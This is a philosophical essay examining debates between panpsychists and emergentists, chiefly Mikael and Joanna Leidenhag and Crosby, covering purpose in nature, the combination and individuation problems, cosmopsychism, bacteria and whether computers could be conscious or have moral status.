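The placement problem is to find room for purposes in the world that scientists describe. A naturalist should be able to say, without mentioning purposes, which natural conditions are enough to produce them. Leidenhag argues that emergentists cannot do this because they insist that purposes are unpredictable. He concludes that they have no grounds for calling purposes natural. But someone who could not have predicted a thing may still be able to identify the conditions that produced it. Crosby has since tried to do this for purposes in *Evolutionary Emergence of Purposive Goals and Values*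 (2023). He follows the philosopher Evan Thompson in linking purpose to life, because living things make themselves, sense their surroundings and adapt their behaviour to them.

The origination problem is Leidenhag's question of how natural selection could have produced non-physical properties and what use they would have been to an organism. An animal's aims would be useful if they affected its behavior, since an animal that wants food will look for it. Much of the problem therefore depends on whether emergent purposes have effects. Leidenhag doubts that they do because, following Kim, he thinks the physical base already seems to cause all the effects. He calls this the epiphenomenalist problem.

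The materialist compatibility problem comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider. If a thing is just a bundle of its properties, and some of a mind's properties are irreducibly non-physical, the mind would seem to be a hybrid, and Crosby could not call it a material thing. He could reject the bundle theory, or stretch the word "material", much as Strawson stretches "physical" to cover experience.

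Leidenhag's own theory is open to some of the same objections. An electron with experience would be a hybrid too, and if physicists can explain its motion without mentioning the experience, the experience seems to have no effect. Nagel suggested in 1979 that mental and physical properties might both derive from something more basic. An arm movement could then have both a mental cause and a complete physical explanation, because the two would overlap. This would help Leidenhag, but as Nagel recognized, the more basic properties might be neither mental nor physical. Nagel was willing to call even that view panpsychism.

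Leidenhag advises Crosby to adopt the theory in Nagel's later book, *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), which treats purpose as fundamental. Nagel thinks a good theory should explain why conscious organisms were likely to arise, and he proposes that nature has teleological laws as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary laws govern what happens next, given how things are now. Teleological laws would also favour steps that lead towards certain results, such as living things with minds. This would require the ordinary laws to leave more than one outcome open. Nagel thinks nature tends to produce beings that can flourish or suffer, but he does not claim that it tends towards the good or that a designer is at work.

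Leidenhag prefers this theory because it treats purpose as basic and so doesn't have to derive it from purposeless matter. But anyone can avoid a hard derivation by declaring the result basic, so Nagel's proposal needs independent support, and he admits that it is speculative. Nobody knows how likely conscious organisms would have been without teleological laws, and biologists have not found that mutations are biased towards producing minds.

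Leidenhag draws on David Oderberg's Aristotelian view of nature to argue that purpose could exist in lifeless things. Oderberg thinks that only living things act for their own sake, but that lifeless things can have functions in a larger process. Evaporation, for example, has a function in the water cycle, and sedimentation has one in the rock cycle. If sediment blocks a region's water supply, that is not part of the rock cycle, so a geologist studying the cycle can ignore it. By contrast, when a stick floats downstream and lodges against a rock, held there by the backwash it creates, nothing in the arrangement has a function. Leidenhag argues that if functions were only a useful fiction, nobody could separate relevant causes from irrelevant ones in this way.

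But people often pick out causes according to their interests. After a house fire, an electrician looks at the wiring and a police officer asks who left the heater on. Likewise, a geologist who wants to understand how rocks form and re-form will pick out the steps that keep recurring, even if those steps serve no purpose. Leidenhag also seems to infer from the usefulness of purposive language that something more than ordinary physical causes exists, an inference he rejected in 2013.

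Even if Oderberg is right, his functions are not what Nagel needs. Evaporation can have a role in the water cycle without experiencing anything, and the cycle can continue forever without tending to produce minds. Conversely, an electron could have some minimal experience but no aim. Panpsychism and fundamental teleology therefore need separate arguments.

Crosby devotes much of a chapter of his 2023 book to answering five of Leidenhag's arguments. He thinks panpsychists underestimate time. For him, matter-energy and time are the only basic factors, and together they keep producing things that did not exist before. In an earlier book he restricted purposive action to conscious beings, but he now attributes purpose to all life, conscious or not. He thinks scientists can discover how minds evolved, but that the deepest answer to why nature produces them is that this is how nature works.

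Crosby compares the emergence of mind with that of democracy, which also depends on complex organization. But people can explain a democracy by describing what voters and officials do, just as they can explain liquidity by describing molecules. The comparison makes emergent purpose plausible insofar as purpose consists of organized behaviour, but it does not explain why any organization should feel like something. Leidenhag answered the book in a review, *Mind and Purpose in Nature* (2024), and they still disagree in the older dispute over brute facts. Crosby accepts nature's creativity without further explanation, while Leidenhag wants something in matter that accounts for it.

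### Does experience make nature valuable?

In *Naturalizing God?*, Leidenhag writes that many religious naturalists want to justify treating nature as having "absolute value". Karl Peters, for example, blames Christianity for adopting from Greek philosophy a division between spirit and matter that made the material world seem like something to escape or conquer. If all matter has a subjective side, as panpsychism holds, that division disappears. Leidenhag counts this as an ethical advantage, since people may have reason to care about nature for its own sake if experience exists throughout it.

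The argument depends on a connection between experience and moral status, which means counting morally for one's own sake. The usual reason for thinking a dog has moral status is that it can suffer and enjoy things, so its life can go well or badly for it. An electron's experience might include nothing like pain or pleasure. If so, nothing anyone did to the electron would be bad for it, and it is hard to see what concern for it would involve.

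It is also unclear what such concern would lead people to do. A river full of mercury contains no fewer particles than a clean one, and carbon would have no less experience in the air than in coal. Environmentalists care about the fish, the forest and the people downstream, and the experience of particles would give them no reason to prefer one arrangement of particles to another. A panpsychist could say that richer experience matters more. But then the fish matter because they can suffer, and a physicalist who believes that fish feel pain can say the same.

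Crosby's account of value is more useful here. He thinks values exist only in the relations between beings with purposes and their surroundings, so a tree can be valuable to a bird as a home. Since he thinks everything alive has purposes, he can say that pollution is bad for a plant whether or not the plant feels anything. He still needs to argue that people should care about a plant's purposes, and he cannot say that a lifeless planet has any value of its own.

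Panpsychism may still affect how people feel about nature. Someone who believes the things around her have something distantly like her own mind may treat them more gently than someone who sees them only as raw material. That would be a useful effect of the belief, but not evidence that it is true or that stones have moral status.

### Does panpsychism explain anything?

Panpsychists have always faced ridicule. Segall (2020), who defends a related view, thinks that perhaps the most forceful dismissal came from Colin McGinn, who called panpsychism comforting nonsense in a reply to Strawson. McGinn also argued that one type of experience does not seem to yield another, so no number of colour experiences would add up to a pain. Particles would then need a great many kinds of experience to account for what people feel, and physicists have found nothing in them that corresponds to such variety.

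Critics often complain, fairly, that nobody could test panpsychism, since an electron would produce the same readings with or without experience. But physicalists have the same problem, because no instrument could show that the electron has no experience. The main theories of mind predict nearly the same measurements, so philosophers have to choose between them by asking which explains more and assumes less.

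Panpsychists have not yet explained much. A critic might say that they explain minds by a mind-making virtue in matter, just as the doctor in Molière's play says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Nagel anticipated this objection and replied that the basic properties would have to imply the mental ones but not the other way round, so that they would be more than a new name for what they explain. A good theory would meet this condition, as atomic theory does. Chemists introduced atoms to explain the proportions in which substances combine, and later used them to explain much else. Panpsychists have no comparable results, and Nagel found it hard even to imagine how anyone could reason back from the minds of animals to the properties of dead matter.

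The most damaging version of this objection for Leidenhag comes from Philip Goff, who has since become a leading defender of panpsychism. In *Why Panpsychism Doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff argued that any number of tiny experiencers could exist without any further subject, such as a person. If that argument is right, the step from the particles in Lisa's brain to Lisa is as brute as the emergentist's step from mindless matter to mind, and Leidenhag can explain her mind no better than the emergentists he criticizes.

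## When many minds make one: the universe, organisms and computers

The gap Goff found between the particles in Lisa's brain and Lisa herself is part of the combination problem, which William James described and William Seager named. David Chalmers divides it into three questions that panpsychists have to answer. The first is how separate subjects could combine into one. The second is how a few simple qualities could yield everything people feel, which was McGinn's worry about colours and pain. The third is how experiences arranged like the particles of a brain could add up to one arranged like a view of a kitchen.

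Philosophers have argued most about subjects. Sam Coleman maintains in *The Real Combination Problem* that subjects cannot combine at all. Mikael Leidenhag (2021), in *Grounding Individuality in Illusion*, reports his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every subject has its own point of view.
2. When two subjects supposedly combine into a third, their points of view either survive or do not.
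3. If a point of view does not survive, its subject has ceased to exist and has not combined with anything.
4. If both survive, there are two points of view where there should be a single, unified one.
5. So subjects cannot combine.

Suppose one tiny subject sees only red and another sees only blue. Someone who sees both colours has neither of their points of view, because each tiny subject sees only one colour.

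Seager accepts that the original subjects do not survive, and in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion* he explores the idea that these small minds fuse into a larger one. But the particles in a brain seem to carry on as before, and an atom that leaves Lisa's brain behaves like any other atom. Luke Roelofs defends the combination of minds and thinks critics sometimes ask for too much. On The Brains Blog, Roelofs points out that nobody could have expected the ancient atomist Epicurus to know how atoms bond. This is a fair reply to critics who demand a full explanation now, but it does not answer Coleman, who argues that no such explanation could be true.

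Critics also charge that panpsychists bring back the brute emergence they reject. As Goff explains in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, panpsychists seem to face problems like those of physicalism if they think Lisa's mind is nothing beyond her particles' experiences, and problems like those of dualism if they think it is something new, with powers of its own. Goff tries to develop a hybrid of these two forms of panpsychism.

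A panpsychist can answer that getting experience from experience is a smaller step than getting it from mindless matter. She is right, and has one mystery to explain instead of the emergentist's two. But Strawson's and Nagel's objections to brute emergence apply to new subjects as well as to new kinds of property. If she accepts a basic law by which particles in a certain arrangement produce Lisa, she can hardly object in principle when O'Connor proposes a similar law for matter without experience.

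Leidenhag quotes Itay Shani, who considers the combination problem as hard as the physicalist's problem with consciousness. Leidenhag concedes that if Shani is right, panpsychism "would lose most of its appeal", and asks whether a theory that begins with one all-embracing mind would do better.

### The universe

Cosmopsychists think the universe as a whole is conscious and that its mind is more basic than any other. They compare the universe to a circle, which is more basic than the semicircles one can draw in it, rather than to a heap of sand, which is less basic than its grains. They therefore don't need to build Lisa's mind out of smaller ones. But Lisa doesn't feel her neighbor's toothache, and if they both belong to one mind, cosmopsychists have to explain why her experience stops where it does, which is called the individuation problem.

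In *Unity Between God and Mind?* (*Sophia*, 2018; in print 2019), Joanna Leidenhag asks whether panpsychists can help pantheists. She thinks pantheists urgently need a clearer account of how everything forms one divine unity. This unity must be what she calls constitutive, meaning that whatever is true of God is true because it is true of the universe, and vice versa. A pantheist who believed God had any feature the universe lacked would be some kind of theist or panentheist instead.

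She then rules out the forms of panpsychism that cannot supply such a unity. Most panpsychists begin with particles, which conflicts with her view that the whole comes first. Others think human minds are something more than the basic mind they come from. She argues that this is impossible if the basic mind is the universe's, because nothing in the universe can exceed the universe. For the same reason, a cosmos without a point of view could not contain people who have one. This leaves constitutive holistic panpsychism, in which every other mind is an aspect of a single cosmic subject.

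The step to a cosmic subject is open to doubt. Joanna Leidenhag allows that the universe may have a property "only in a particular aspect". In that sense, it has a point of view simply because Lisa is in it, as a choir has a soprano voice because one of its members does. A pantheist could accept this without believing in a cosmic mind, but she would then have to find the universe's unity in something other than consciousness.

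Joanna Leidenhag distinguishes six overlapping individuation problems for cosmopsychists. They must explain how one mind gives rise to many subjects, and why particular qualities and experiences belong to some of these subjects and not to others. They must also explain why each subject's awareness is limited, how a thinly structured cosmos can contain such compact minds, and why the division doesn't continue until every stone and every pair of stones is a subject too.

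She finds no developed solution. Shani compares the cosmic mind with an ocean in which people are stable whirlpools. She objects that people have no powers of their own if a whirlpool is nothing but moving water, and that Shani comes close to dualism when he adds that a person's perspective is also independent of the ocean's. Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager picture a perfectly smooth painting, any part of which is just as smooth, but nothing in such a painting marks where a part begins. They also point to the patches of colour in a single visual field, but the patches do not see anything. Freya Mathews thinks a self forms wherever a system works to maintain itself. Mathews admits that such systems have imprecise boundaries, yet she also holds that the boundaries between subjects are real.

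Joanna Leidenhag thinks Goff's proposal, which he calls grounding by subsumption, is the most promising. On this view, Lisa's mind is an aspect of the unified cosmic mind, and every truth about her holds because of facts about that mind. Goff admits that the relation remains mysterious. A pantheist might tolerate mystery in an account of God, but Joanna Leidenhag thinks the cosmic mind would also be hard to worship. It would have every experience as its own, including both the torturer's and the victim's. It could not reconcile these experiences or form a plan, because any further thought would be an addition to the minds it contains. Goff himself suspects that the consciousness of the universe is "simply a mess".

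She also argues that people would lack the kind of free will that requires being able to do otherwise, so that when they ruined a river, the universe would really be harming itself. This would undermine the concern for the earth that draws many people to pantheism. A pantheist could reasonably reply that if Lisa's decision to dump waste is an aspect of what the universe does, it is still Lisa's decision, and many philosophers think that is enough for blame. Joanna Leidenhag leaves this possibility open in a note.

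The individuation problem is harder to answer, because Coleman's argument also applies from the top down. Lisa feels calm and has no toothache. A cosmic mind that feels both her calm and her neighbour's toothache does not feel calm without toothache, so it is hard to see how her experience could be part of the cosmic one.

Pantheists can avoid these problems by not relying on panpsychism. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that pantheism in general implies nothing about the nature of mind. Spinoza thought there was only one substance, of which all particular things are modes, and Joanna Leidenhag cites a scholar who finds constitutive unity in this view. Like Schopenhauer, she worries that calling a universe without a mind God only gives it a second name. Crosby would disagree, since he reveres nature as the source of life without supposing that it thinks. Leidenhag sets out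 to show only that pantheists gain little from current panpsychism, and she does. She does not rule out other ways for them to explain why the universe matters religiously.

A more radical response is to deny that Lisa and her neighbour are ultimately distinct. Mikael Leidenhag examines this idea in Advaita Vedānta, the Indian philosophical school whose foundations Śaṅkara laid in the eighth century. He taught that only Brahman, pure consciousness, is ultimately real, and that each person's true self is Brahman. Individuals are neither fully real nor simply non-existent, and people mistake them for ultimate reality because of *māyā*, or illusion. Nobody then has to explain how small subjects combine to form a person or how a cosmic mind divides, because ultimately neither happens.

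Joanna Leidenhag dismisses the view that individuality is an illusion as unsatisfying at best and self-refuting at worst. Mikael Leidenhag is more patient with it and defends Śaṅkara against Stafford Betty, who asked, "Who has ever seemed to suffer who did not really suffer?" Mikael replies that Śaṅkara denies only that suffering belongs to ultimate reality, not that people feel it.

Mikael Leidenhag himself objects that Śaṅkara's followers cannot say what the illusion is. If it is something other than Brahman, Brahman is not the only reality, and if it is part of Brahman, Brahman is not undivided. One modern interpreter calls the matter inscrutable. Others appeal to divine play, which might explain why there is an illusion but not what it consists of. Calling the illusion neither real nor unreal does not help either, because the illusion was supposed to explain why there appear to be things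 of that kind. Rāmānuja, a later critic of Śaṅkara, held that individual souls are real but depend on Brahman. This view avoids the difficulty about illusion but brings back the combination and individuation problems.

Betty's question seems to mean more than Mikael Leidenhag allows. Strawson told Dennett that seeming to have an experience is having one. If Lisa seems to herself to be calm while her neighbour seems to himself to be in pain, there are two limited points of view, whatever their ultimate status. The individuation problem is about these points of view. Mikael Leidenhag ends the article by calling for more work, so he still has no solution for his own panpsychism.

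### A bacterium

Panpsychists need a way to tell which collections of matter are subjects. In a note to the 2016 article on Murphy, Mikael Leidenhag refers to two panpsychists, Griffin and D. S. Clarke.

Griffin (1998), in *Unsnarling the World-Knot*, separates compound individuals from aggregates, such as billiard balls. The smallest parts of a billiard ball may each have a trace of experience and spontaneity, but nothing coordinates them, so their spontaneous movements average out and a physicist can predict where the ball will roll. In a compound individual, the parts give rise to a further, dominant series of experiences. Each of these unifies something from the parts' experiences and then influences the parts in return. A person's mind is related to their brain cells in this way, and Griffin supposes that each cell also has a much simpler centre of experience. To decide whether something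 is a compound individual, he asks whether its behaviour seems to require a central agent with some spontaneity.

This gives Griffin an answer to Coleman. Lisa's point of view is a new one that draws on those of her cells without containing them, and the cells keep their own. In the 2021 article Mikael Leidenhag objects that tiny experiences cannot add up to a unified one, but Griffin's dominant experience is not a sum. The main difficulty for Griffin is that a new subject has to appear and then act on its own parts. He accepts this and concludes that an electron in a living body behaves differently from one in a stone, though he knows that physicists regard all electrons as identical. Mikael Leidenhag rejects downward causation when emergentists propose it, so he would need a reason to accept it from Griffin.

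Griffin includes bacteria among compound individuals only tentatively. He is more confident about cells with a nucleus, like those in the human body. But he thinks the organelles in these cells may also be compound individuals, and he mentions the widely accepted theory that organelles descend from captured bacteria. That gives him some reason to include free-living bacteria too.

The behaviour of a bacterium is less encouraging. When it swims towards glucose, proteins on its surface detect the sugar, chemical changes inside it briefly record the earlier level, and the difference between the current and earlier levels affects how often it changes direction. No step in this process seems to need a central agent. That might be evidence against the bacterium having a mind, but it also reveals a problem with Griffin's test. A panpsychist who agrees with Eddington that physics describes only how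 matter behaves should not expect physical explanations to fail wherever there is a mind.

In *Panpsychism and the Religious Attitude*, Clarke attributes mentality to all natural bodies with unified and persisting organization. In the version Mikael Leidenhag cites, these bodies must also maintain themselves against their environments. A bacterium does this by repairing its membrane, replacing its proteins and pumping out poisons. A stone lasts longer but does nothing to preserve itself. The universe seems to fail the test because it has no environment. According to Bober's review of the book, Clarke does appear to reject a universal mind.

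But a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air. Clarke could reply that a flame is not unified enough, but he would then have to say how much unity a mind requires. Self-maintenance and consciousness may also be less closely linked than he thinks. Blackburne, Liardi and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibilist emergence for the science of consciousness*, suggest that the self-producing character of life may promote a kind of emergence that is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. A bacterium could therefore maintain itself and feel nothing. Lewtas (2016) ties the combination of minds to physical structure, so he can say that brains have the right structure and trees do not. This avoids conscious tables and world souls, but he still has to explain why some structures produce a subject.

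### Computers

Mikael Leidenhag does not appear to have written about whether a computer could be conscious. He comes closest in *Saved through technology* (2020), an article on transhumanism, the movement to radically enhance human abilities through science. The article discusses mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer, but focuses mainly on religion. He argues that whether Christianity and transhumanism conflict depends on how one understands salvation. Any conclusion about machine minds must therefore be inferred from his other views.

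If every physical entity has an experiential dimension, the particles in a computer chip have one, and so do the particles in a brick. This doesn't settle whether the computer itself is a subject, so a panpsychist needs a further reason to think it is one.

Griffin denies that ordinary computers have "any level of unified experience". He does not rule out silicon on principle, and he allows that life elsewhere might use other materials. But he thinks human consciousness needs a brain made of billions of units whose own experience is about as rich as that of living cells, and that such units need simpler compound individuals beneath them. Ordinary computers have nothing of the kind. Chip design gives him some support, because engineers try to prevent the stray movement of a few electrons from changing a result. His main evidence for the intermediate levels is that evolution took some four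 billion years to produce minds like ours. But evolution also took a very long time to produce flight, and engineers achieved it without feathers or living cells.

A computer fails Clarke's test on two counts, because it is not a natural body and it depends on people for power and repairs. Neither fact is likely to matter. A patient on life support also depends on machines and other people, and she may be conscious, although her cells still maintain themselves. A robot that found its own electricity and replaced its worn parts would maintain itself, and it is unclear why being designed should prevent it from feeling anything.

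It is also unclear what the subject would be. A chatbot's program can run on many chips at once and hold thousands of separate conversations, so the candidates include a single chip, the whole data centre, the program and each conversation. A panpsychist who cannot say why Lisa's mind ends at her skull has no obvious way to choose among them.

Chalmers, who takes panpsychism seriously, is much more open to machine minds. A HedWeb review of his work describes his principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system is also conscious. He supports it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace Lisa's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour would not change. If her experience faded along the way, she would at some stage sincerely praise the taste of her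 coffee while hardly tasting it, and she could not notice the change. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her experience would stay the same.

Mikael Leidenhag would probably not accept this as it stands. If multiple realizability is neutral about what exists, as he argues against Murphy, a machine's working like a brain would not by itself show that it has a mind. But Chalmers also proposes a law that connects organization with experience, and to reject it Leidenhag would have to explain why Lisa could lose her experience without being able to tell. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines that reproduce the workings of a brain in fine detail. It does not show whether a chatbot with a very different organization is conscious.

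The disagreement matters for uploading. If Griffin is right, a perfect computer copy of Lisa would talk about her childhood and her fear of death but would not be conscious. Chalmers's principle implies that the copy would be conscious, although it might still be a different person from Lisa.

### Moral status

If a computer's particles have experiences but do not form a larger subject, those experiences would not give the computer moral status, because switching it off would be bad for nobody. A bacterium might be a subject and still, like the electron, feel neither pleasure nor pain. Taking antibiotics would then cause it no suffering, though Crosby might still say that doing so frustrates the bacterium's purposes.

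Bober reports that Clarke instead justifies attributing minds to creatures we do not interact with by extending to them the care and concern that underlie human cooperation. This is risky if we then use the attribution to show that they deserve concern, because the attribution was itself based on concern. People can also become attached to chatbots, and their affection is not evidence that a chatbot feels anything. Clarke's restriction to natural bodies excludes chatbots, but only by assuming that artificial things have no minds.

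The hardest case would be a machine that reproduced a human brain in detail and asked its owner not to switch it off. If Chalmers is right, its interests would count as much as a person's, but if Griffin is right, it would have none, and someone who gave up a great deal to protect it would help nobody. The owner could not use Mikael Leidenhag's panpsychism to decide between them, because it includes no account of when many small experiences make one subject.
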